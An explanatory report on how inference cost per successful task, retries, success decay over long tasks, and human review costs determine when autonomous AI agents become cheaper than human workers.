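# How inference cost per successful task shapes which autonomous agent deployments happen first

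## What an autonomous agent's work costs

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. People use agents to fix software, change hotel bookings and analyse scientific data, and some use them to commit fraud or break into computers. Each run uses computing power, which someone has to pay for even if the run achieves nothing. This expense is called the inference cost, and it is separate from the cost of training the model.

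Price may determine which of the tasks an agent can do are actually given to it. Suppose an agent can do two jobs equally well for $40 each, and that the first would take an accountant three hours and the second would take a clerk fifteen minutes. An employer has a reason to automate only the first. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) argues that wide adoption depends on whether the benefit of the work exceeds the inference cost, and on whether that cost is lower than that of equivalent human labour. An agent breaks even when its full cost equals the cost of the best alternative, or the value of the result if nobody would otherwise do the work. A fraudster likewise compares the agent's full cost with the expected takings. If price is holding back uses that are already technically possible, each fall in cost should make some of them worthwhile, and someone who tracks costs could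 predict roughly which.

### Tokens, steps and attempts

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average a few characters. Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for the tokens it writes (output). Output includes "thinking" tokens, which the model writes as it works through a problem before answering and which the user may never see. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices.

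A step is one call to the model, usually followed by a tool action. The model outputs a request for a file, a search or a test run, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as more text. An attempt is one complete run at a task, whether it succeeds or fails. A verifier determines whether the attempt succeeded, and may be a test suite, a proof checker or a person.

The number of steps depends on the model as well as the task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 77 technical tasks, allowing up to three hours per task. Among the tasks each model solved, the median number of steps was 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 218 for MiniMax M3.

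### How the cost of one attempt builds up

The model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the agent's software typically sends the whole history again at every step: the instructions, the earlier outputs, each file and error message. If every step adds t tokens, step k reads about k × t of them, and a run of n steps reads

t + 2t + 3t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

input tokens in all, a derivation that *Agentic Context Management* (2026) sets out. Doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. With 2,000 new tokens a step, 100 steps read about 10 million input tokens and 200 steps about 40 million. At $5 a million that is about $50 and $201. The shorter run gathers only 200,000 tokens of text, but the model reads each of them about fifty times on average. Measured runs look much like this: in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of all tokens were input.

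Providers soften the effect with caching. They keep the processed history for a while and charge much less to read it again, though usually somewhat more than the ordinary input price to store it in the first place. Suppose each step stores its 2,000 new tokens once and reads everything earlier from the cache. At list prices of late November 2026 the input side of the two runs then costs:

| Price per million tokens: ordinary input / cache write / cache read | 100 steps, no cache | 100 steps, cached | 200 steps, no cache | 200 steps, cached |
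|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models: $5 / $6.25 / $0.50 | $50.50 | $6.20 | $201.00 | $22.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $10 / $0.40 | $80.80 | $5.96 | $321.60 | $19.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $10 / $0.20 | $80.80 | $3.98 | $321.60 | $11.96 |

A 200-step run costs about half as much on Fable 5.2 as on the older Claude models, even though Fable 5.2 has the higher headline price. Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the total cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching therefore only delays the point at which rereading overtakes new text as the larger expense, which is about 26 steps for the older Claude models, 51 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 101 for Fable 5.2.

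The discount on cached input greatly reduces the cost of very long runs. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Fable 5.2 used 210.7 million tokens per attempt and cost $105, or about 50 cents per million. At Anthropic's ordinary input price, those tokens would have cost almost $1,700. The earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer than half as many tokens, 88.8 million, but cost $235 per attempt. This is probably due in large part to OpenAI's price for that model's cached input, which is $1 per million tokens, five times Fable 5.2's rate.

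The cache discount applies only if the beginning of the text stays the same from one call to the next. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that agents which rearrange or refetch their context at each turn, as some research agents do, reuse 1% of it or less. Trimming an agent's history to a fixed size avoids the quadratic growth, but each trim changes the text and loses some of the cache. The cache also expires. Anthropic's cheaper option lasts five minutes, so if a test suite runs for ten, the buyer may have to pay to store the agent's whole history again, unless they have paid twice the ordinary input price for an hour's storage.

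Output makes up a much larger share of an agent's spending than of its tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down a coding agent's spending at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it on their own hardware). At low thinking effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the spending, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the spending. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading the cache was the largest expense in every phase of the work. The results are compatible because the balance depends on how much an agent rereads. The Kimi figures imply that an output token costs about fifty times as much as a cached one, so rereading costs more than output only when an agent rereads more than about fifty tokens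 for each one it writes. In the Kimi runs, it reread 25.

Some charges don't depend on tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per thousand web searches, and Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour to host an agent's session. These charges are small, but the cost of specialised hardware may not be. *OWE-Bench* leaves it out of its cost figures, although one model occupied a graphics processor for 714 hours over 56 attempts at the benchmark's seven tasks that need one.

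All this makes the cost of an attempt hard to predict. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. The models also underestimated how many tokens they would need when asked beforehand.

### From an attempt to a success

A buyer who wants finished work also pays for the failed attempts, so cost per successful task is all spending on attempts divided by the number of tasks completed. For a single task, Erol and colleagues write this as C/R, where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

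The factor 1/R is the expected number of attempts per success, N. The buyer always pays for a first attempt. With probability 1 − R it fails, and the buyer then needs another N attempts on average. So N = 1 + (1 − R) × N, which gives N = 1/R. An agent that costs $6 per attempt costs $24 per success if it succeeds a quarter of the time and $8 if it succeeds three quarters of the time. If it never succeeds, its cost per success is infinite, however cheap its tokens are.

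This derivation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that a verifier recognises failure for free, and that the buyer can keep retrying indefinitely, though real buyers set a cap. Free verification is a reasonable assumption for software with a good test suite, but not for much office work. In a banking service task, for example, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts tokens at only 20 to 25% of an agent's variable running cost, with human oversight making up most of the rest.

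An average over many tasks also doesn't behave like the R of one task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, twenty times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every task had that same chance of success, the model would have passed all twenty attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. One attempt was therefore enough for nearly half the tasks, and all the failures were in the rest. Dividing average cost by average success gives the spending per success over the whole set, which can be far below the cost of getting a particular hard task done.

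A model with cheaper tokens can still have a higher C/R. In March 2026, a million input tokens plus a million output tokens listed at $14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $30 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the general tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), however, Gemini used twice as many tokens as Claude, which narrowed the gap to $0.51 against $0.63 per attempt. Gemini also passed all three trials on only 55.9% of tasks, compared with 70.8% for Claude. The cost per task passed in all three trials was therefore $2.74 for Gemini and $2.67 for Claude. This reversal is narrow and uses a strict definition of success, and other models with cheap tokens in the same comparison remained cheap by this measure, such as GLM-5 Turbo at $0.58.

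A model with a lower list price can cost more to run because it uses more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) compared eight models in pairs on nine sets of questions and found that this happened in 21.8% of the comparisons, mainly because of the number of thinking tokens. Token use can also make agents differ in cost when their list prices are identical. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same list prices for input, output and caching, but an attempt on *OWE-Bench* cost $52 with Sol and $39 with Sonnet, for similar scores.

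At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task, according to CloudZero, a company that sells cost-tracking software. OpenAI said it had trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowered the cost per task. Cost per task is a sound measure, but it does not always favour the more expensive model. On *OWE-Bench*, Astra used fewer tokens than Fable 5.2 but cost more than twice as much and scored lower. Where cheap models already succeed nearly every time, improving the success rate saves little. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) tested several models on 30 competition mathematics problems in single calls. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents per correct answer, while GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents.

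### The comparison with a person

The human cost baseline is the cost of paying a qualified person to produce the same result. Erol and colleagues estimate it from the qualifications a problem requires, the hourly rate for people with those qualifications, and the time a typical problem takes. They also assume that the expert is almost always right, which somewhat overstates human accuracy. The cost ratio is the agent's inference cost on a task divided by the person's cost.

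Researchers also often measure an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon has an R of one half on four-hour tasks, so its cost per success on them is 2C. If the person who would otherwise do the work costs $75 an hour, the job is worth $300 and the agent breaks even at $150 an attempt, before counting the cost of checking its work. The horizon does not measure the agent's cost, so two agents could share a four-hour horizon while one costs $5 an attempt and the other $500.

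Agents' costs rise only loosely with the hours a person would need, so the shortest human tasks will not necessarily become cheap first. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each software problem would take a developer, and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. About 7% of the problems rated under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. Success rates can track human time just as loosely. In *CFAgentBench*, the tasks quickest for people, which involved holding back payments over insurance certificates, were the hardest for the agents. None of the three models tested got any of them right five times out of five, though the group of tasks was small.

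### Cost, price and bill

The developer's cost is what the company spends on chips, electricity and staff to serve the tokens. Price lists do not disclose this cost and are a poor guide to it, because companies also set prices in response to rivals. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the premium for reasoning models, which think before they answer, fell from 83 times the price of ordinary models to about half that price within two quarters. It attributes the drop to the entry of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight competitor, although part of the drop may have occurred because that model was cheaper to run.

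Developers advertise a list price per token, but users may pay much more or less than that. OpenAI lists a million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra at $4 on its slowest tier, $8 on the standard tier and $24 on the fastest. Promotions and negotiated discounts lower the bill. Subscriptions don't charge by the token. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 both by the token and through monthly plans, and a subscriber who stays within a plan's limits pays nothing extra for a failed attempt.

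The relevant cost depends on who runs the agent. A business compares its bill with a wage. A developer that uses its own model pays only the cost of serving it, and someone using an open-weight model can pay for rented or purchased hardware instead of the leading companies' list prices. In *CFAgentBench*, running the forty tasks five times each cost between $0.78 and $2.98 with open-weight models bought through an intermediary. The same number of tokens would have cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8, before any caching. If a cheap model is good enough for a task, using an agent for it can break even well before the prices of the leading models would suggest.

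## Retries and longer tasks: what the mathematical models predict

### Retrying tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula C/R assumes that every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, so retrying doesn't change the cost per successful task. When a company works through a queue of tasks, however, the easy ones succeed early and leave the queue, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) calculates how much this adds to the cost. In its model, after each failure the agent's software restores the original files and instructions and starts again with nothing from the failed run, until a verifier accepts the result or the attempts reach a cap.

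Suppose that half the tasks have a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt, the other half have a 0.1 chance, and every attempt costs c. One attempt per task completes half of them, at 2c per success. Only a tenth of the failures are easy tasks, so a second attempt succeeds 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Allowing a second attempt after a failure raises the share completed to 59% and the average cost per task to 1.5c, so each success costs 1.5c/0.59, or about 2.54c. If every task had a 0.5 chance, two attempts would complete 75% for the same 1.5c, and the cost per success would stay at 2c. The whole increase therefore comes from the spread in difficulty. Huang shows that with two attempts, the proportional increase in cost per success equals the variance of the tasks' success chances divided by the share completed, which here is 0.16/0.59, or 27%.

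The average cost per success understates the cost of the last few successes. In the example, the second round adds 0.5c of spending per task and completes another 9% of the tasks, so each added success costs 5.6c. In a third round, each added success would cost 9.1c. Another attempt is worth allowing only if a finished task is worth more than this marginal cost.

To see the effect in real runs, Huang used records released by Bai and colleagues, in which the coding agent OpenHands, running GPT-5, attempted each of 500 software problems four times. Huang put each problem's recorded runs in every possible order, stopped each sequence at the first success and averaged the results.

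| Attempts allowed | Problems completed | Spending per problem | Cost per successful task | Cost of each success added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The cost per success nearly doubles, but the sums are small. Ten dollars pays for eight minutes of a developer's time at $75 an hour, so a fourth attempt would be well worth the money for almost any bug that a company wants fixed. The 30% of problems on which all four attempts failed are a bigger concern. The chance of solving them falls with each failed attempt, and at some point a stronger model or a person becomes cheaper.

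The increase varies with the type of work. Going from one attempt to four raised the cost per success by a median of 77% across twelve other coding set-ups, but by only 24% for four customer-service agents handling airline and telecom requests. All these figures rest on the assumption that the agent learns nothing from its failures. An agent that can read the error message from its last run may do better on the second attempt than Huang's model predicts.

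*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of AI agent measurements from the non-profit METR, gives an idea of how much success rates can vary between tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on that last third, and each attempt costs c. The first attempt then costs 2c per success. Retrying only the failures, the second, third and fourth attempts cost 6c, 10c and 18c per additional success. Even with unlimited retries, GPT-5 would complete at most two thirds of the tasks.

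### How success falls with length

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord modelled how quickly success falls with task length by assuming a constant hazard rate. Under this assumption, the agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task, however far it has got.

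The rule follows from cutting a task of L human hours into short slices of d hours. If the hazard rate is h per hour, the agent gets through one slice with probability 1 − hd, and through all L/d of them with probability (1 − hd)^(L/d). As the slices shrink, this approaches e^(−hL). By definition, the agent succeeds half the time when L equals its 50% time horizon, T. So e^(−hT) = 0.5, and

success rate = 0.5^(L/T).

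Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By the same rule, an agent should manage 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, 90% at a seventh and 99% at a seventieth. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole, and that the agents of the time seldom recovered from their mistakes.

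Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard rule. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis for agents too. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive. It adds one number, the shape k, and for an agent with horizon T it can be written

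success rate = 0.5^((L/T)^k).

When k = 1, this is Ord's original rule. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and Ord found that consistency persuasive. He puts k at about 0.6 for the typical agent and 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but k had hardly changed over the years.

A lower k improves the odds on tasks longer than T and worsens them on shorter ones. An agent with a five-hour horizon should reach 99% reliability on tasks of about four minutes under constant hazard, but only on tasks of about sixteen seconds if k = 0.6. Both figures are doubtful, because METR also fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows the horizons at the reliability that much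 useful work requires.

### The two curves in dollars

Suppose an agent costs $0.22 a step and takes 80 steps for each hour that a person would need. One attempt at a task of L hours then costs $17.60 × L, and dividing by the success rate gives

cost per successful task = $17.60 × L × 2^((L/T)^k).

The table assumes T = 5 hours, a professional who costs $150 an hour, and no cost for checking. It uses a Weibull shape parameter of 0.7, which is within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models.

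| Length of task | Person | Success rate, constant hazard | Cost per success, constant hazard | Success rate, Weibull | Cost per success, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $300 | 76% | $46 | 69% | $51 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | 33% | $427 | 38% | $369 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | 3.6% | $11,767 | 12.5% | $3,375 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | 0.4% | $180,224 | 5.1% | $13,744 |

For a day's work, the two curves give similar costs, and the agent is much cheaper than the person under both. For a week's work, the costs differ by a factor of 13. The result is also sensitive to the shape parameter. At 0.6, Ord's typical value, the 40-hour task costs about $7,900.

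Halving the price of a step halves the cost per success. Lengthening the horizon T can have a larger effect because T appears in the exponent of the expected number of attempts per success. Under constant hazard, doubling T from five hours to ten cuts the expected number of attempts at a 40-hour task from 256 to 16. Under the Weibull curve, the number falls from about 20 to 6.

The same contrast shows up in the length of task at which the agent stops being cheaper. If w is the person's hourly cost and c is the agent's cost per human hour, the constant-hazard agent breaks even when c × L × 2^(L/T) = w × L. The L outside the exponent cancels, which leaves

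L = T × log₂(w/c).

At these prices, the break-even length under constant hazard is 15.5 hours. Halving the price of a step adds exactly T, or five hours, while doubling the horizon doubles the break-even length to 31 hours. Under the Weibull curve, the break-even length is 25 hours, rising to 37 if the price halves or 50 if the horizon doubles. For lower prices alone to bring the cost of the 40-hour task down to the person's $6,000, steps would have to become 30 times cheaper under constant hazard but only 2.3 times cheaper under the Weibull curve. Whether cheaper tokens could make agents competitive on week-long work without any gain in reliability therefore depends heavily on which curve is right.

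The data include too few long tasks to settle that. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its suite of 228, and had measured human times for only five of them. The 24- and 40-hour rows are extrapolations. The five-hour horizon was about right for Claude Opus 4.5 but is now out of date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for its successor, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe further gains since. With T = 12, the 40-hour task costs about $7,100 under constant hazard and $3,500 under the Weibull curve. Cost still rises steeply with the longer horizon, but the steep rise starts at longer tasks.

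Two simplifications make the table's long tasks look cheaper than they would be. The table uses the same cost for every step, but later steps cost more if the agent rereads its whole history, and a 40-hour task takes 3,200 steps. The table also divides by an average of the success rate R. If tasks differ in difficulty, this understates the expected cost of retrying the same task until it succeeds, because the average of 1/R across tasks is at least as large as 1 divided by the average R.

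### Does the risk really fall during a task?

One possible explanation for Hamilton's result is that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has probably understood it and is less likely to fail later. Ord had pointed out another explanation in 2025. If some tasks carry a higher hazard per hour than others, the agent fails the hard ones at short lengths, and the successes at long lengths come mainly from the easy ones. The average curve then flattens even if the hazard never changes within any task. The same selection makes retries expensive. It could also explain part of the human figure, since METR's human data pool people of different ability.

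*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations. Any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises. In a simulation where the hazard was constant within each task but difficulty varied between tasks, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the value Ord gives for real agents.

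Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how far difficulty alone decides the outcome. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, but did find signs that it rises for the strongest models. These signs appeared in all five of the strongest models in METR's older data and in nine of ten in the newer data, but in none of those ten when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times.

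Even this assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, with chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the result of the one before. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps was 31 percentage points lower when the chain ran to 96. The largest single cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, although it added only 144 tokens on Qwen3-8B. These results show that a step can become harder simply because it belongs to a longer task, but arithmetic chains are very different from agents' work, and the results don't show that long software tasks behave the same way.

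Other measurements are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 22% of the long tasks, compared with the 33% a constant hazard would predict, and the paper suggests that agents tend to persist in their errors. But the ten models' average completion rate stopped falling between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more direct sign that errors lead to further errors. File edits by one GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder files probably account for some of that gap.

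The time a task takes people is an imperfect scale for any of these curves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily, so the hazard per human minute can't be uniform across that range.

This matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to break a long task into pieces, but it doesn't change the bill for a company that attempts each task once, because only the average success rate matters in that case.

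### Checking a long task in parts

The $180,000 in the table assumes that the buyer learns of a failure only at the end of the attempt and then starts again from nothing. Few people would run a week-long project like that. Suppose instead that they divide the 40-hour task into n equal parts, check each part free of charge and retry only the parts that fail. The cost becomes

$17.60 × L × 2^((L/(nT))^k),

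which approaches $704, the price of a single attempt, as the parts get shorter. The table compares several ways of running the same task, again with T = 5 hours and a Weibull shape of 0.7.

| How the 40-hour task is run | Constant hazard | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| One piece, checked at the end | $180,200 | $13,700 |
| One piece, stopped at the first fatal error and restarted from the beginning | $32,400 | $3,300 |
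| Two 20-hour parts, each checked | $11,300 | $4,400 |
| Five 8-hour parts, each checked | $2,100 | $1,800 |
| Twenty 2-hour parts, each checked | $930 | $1,010 |
| Twenty 2-hour parts, checked only at the end | $180,200 | $1,040,000 |

Splitting the task into twenty checked parts removes the wall under either curve, and the agent then costs about a sixth as much as the person. The first few checks produce most of the saving. Under constant hazard, one check at the halfway point removes 94% of the cost. Once the parts are shorter than T, the cost is slightly higher under the Weibull curve because it gives lower success rates on short tasks.

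Stopping a failing run early also helps, though less than resuming from the last good point. But failing runs may be hard to spot early in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, which found that errors typically began early but produced visible symptoms late, so the buyer keeps paying for steps that can no longer lead to success.

The last row shows what happens without the checks, when all twenty parts must succeed together. Under constant hazard, this is exactly as likely as finishing the whole task in one go, so splitting gains nothing. Under the Weibull curve, each part begins again at the high initial hazard, so the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.07% instead of 5%, and the cost rises about 76-fold. But this penalty exists only if the hazard falls during a task. If the low shape parameter comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, as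 Zhao's analysis allows, splitting without checks does no harm in the model. It might even help if shorter inputs make each step easier. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short chain. In real work, a check would have to supply that correct value.

In practice, splitting the job into checked parts would cost more than $930. Checks are rarely free, and if each check took fifteen minutes of a $150-an-hour reviewer's time, they would add about $1,000. The parts will also differ in difficulty. If one of the twenty had a 1% chance of success per attempt instead of 76%, that part alone would cost about $3,500, four times as much as the other nineteen together. If the agent could never do that part, no amount of spending on retries would finish the job, and METR's figures for GPT-5 suggest that such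 tasks are common near an agent's horizon. Using smaller parts won't necessarily help either, since Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a two-minute task is hardly easier for AI than a thirty-minute one.

### Splitting to the limit

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, which received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position.

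No outside verifier checked the moves. The system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out responses that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If the model gives the right move with probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the right one wins by a lead of three with probability

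p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³).

If the model errs once in a thousand moves, it would almost certainly make a mistake within the first several thousand without voting. Voting reduces the chance of an error on any one move to about one in a billion and the chance of any error in the whole million moves to about 0.1%, and the actual run had no errors.

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s, barely faster than the number of steps. But if each call handles several moves, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences have to match for their votes to count. Under the same formula, a cheap model cost less overall. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake.

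Voting worked because the errors were largely independent. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. If a model misunderstands a task the same way on every attempt, voting selects the wrong answer. The experiment also began with a known strategy and a ready-made division into steps, and many long tasks have neither.

Passing work between agents also uses tokens. In an example from *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), one agent uses 300 tokens on three steps. Dividing the steps among three agents adds two handoffs of 45 tokens each, for a total of 390. The paper also cites tests on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark whose steps must follow a strict order, where every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent with checks along the way avoids most of these problems.

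Ordinary agent software already splits some tasks. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that divides tasks, verifies the parts and repairs the faulty ones. It divided all but 16 of 104 everyday tasks. Tasks split into five parts took 117 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those left whole, presumably because the system divided harder tasks into more parts.

### Which tasks can be checked in parts

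Some work consists of many small, unrelated jobs. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, and neither curve gives a reason to expect a lower success rate on each problem than on any other one-hour task. Processing a backlog of invoices is similar. If someone can check each invoice separately, the total hours in the contract should have little effect on the cost per success.

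METR chooses tasks that can't be broken up so easily. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A hundred agents can't work on the pieces at once, but the work can still be checked as it proceeds. If each fix has its own test, the agent can save a working version after every one and return to it when the next attempt fails. Similarly, an agent can port and test a large program one module at a time, use a proof checker to verify each lemma of a formal proof before relying on it, or reconcile accounts against bank statements month by month. In all of these tasks, the relevant length is the time between checks, which may be an hour or two in a project of several weeks.

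The checks have to test what the later parts depend on. Every module of a program can pass its own tests even if the modules use different definitions of a date or a customer number, and the error appears only when someone assembles them. The cost of a long software project then depends partly on how far back the agent has to go when the final test fails.

Work that depends on an early judgment is hardest to divide. A research team may not learn that it chose the wrong question until the results come in, and a good intermediate report doesn't prove that the direction was right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a related weakness in current models. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. For a task like that, an employer can't retry cheaply or check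 the first fifth of the work before paying for the rest.

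## Checking, undetected errors and who bears the loss

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that checking is free and reliable. When a person has to check the work, the cost of a finished task should include that person's time and the cost of any mistakes they miss.

### The full break-even condition

Suppose an attempt costs c in inference and v in review, and the reviewer accepts a share a of all attempts. Some accepted results are wrong. If these undetected errors make up a share u of all attempts, and each causes a loss of L, then

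cost per accepted result = (c + v)/a + (u/a) × L.

The first part is the earlier formula for cost per success, with the cost of review added and acceptance in place of success. The second part spreads the losses over the accepted results. The break-even comparison works as before, except that a person's cost now includes losses from their own errors.

If each attempt by an agent costs $2 in inference and $10 in review, and the reviewer accepts 80% of attempts, inference and review cost $12/0.8 = $15 per accepted result. If 2% of all attempts contain errors that the reviewer misses, one accepted result in forty is wrong. At $50 per error, this adds an average of $1.25 to each accepted result, for a total of $16.25. At $5,000 per error, it adds $125, for a total of $140.

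The inference bill does not indicate how large L is. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, treat risk as a cost separate from tokens and money, because a mistaken deletion uses few tokens and may be impossible to reverse. Reviewing such an action at the end of the attempt is too late, so someone has to approve it beforehand, while the agent waits.

### When review costs more than the work

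In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated the review cost of office work. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare unlabelled deliverables from AI models and from people. On a subset of 220 tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, at a cost of $361. Inference with GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, but an expert took 109 minutes to judge a deliverable, at a cost of $86.

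GPT-5 looks 474 times cheaper than the professional when only inference is counted. Publicity for the benchmark used this kind of comparison. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, with the caveat that the figures left out the human work a real setting would need.

Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled a more realistic procedure, in which an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough. With h for the cost of the person, the expected cost is

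c + v + (1 − a) × h.

Experts preferred GPT-5's version to the professional's 39% of the time, so the cost is about $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the cost is ($0.76 + $86) / 0.39, or about $222.

| Model | Share accepted | Times cheaper than a person: inference alone | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
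| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had by far the cheapest inference, but it was the only model that cost more than a person once review was included. Both procedures break even when a equals (c + v)/h, which is about 24% here, almost all of it due to review. Free inference would have saved GPT-5's user only 76 cents a task. Even a free model whose every deliverable passed would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the professional, because the user would still pay $86 for review.

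The result depends much more on the standard of acceptance. GPT-5's work was accepted only if it beat a professional's, but when other experts reviewed the tasks it had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the losing deliverables bad or catastrophic. An employer who rejected only those would turn down at most 18% of GPT-5's work, and the one-try cost would fall from $307 to about $150. Patwardhan and colleagues also think their repeated-try figures are biased against the models, since a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

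Leaving out serious mistakes, by contrast, makes the $54 saving from the one-try procedure look too large. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or under 2% of everything it produced, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the saving.

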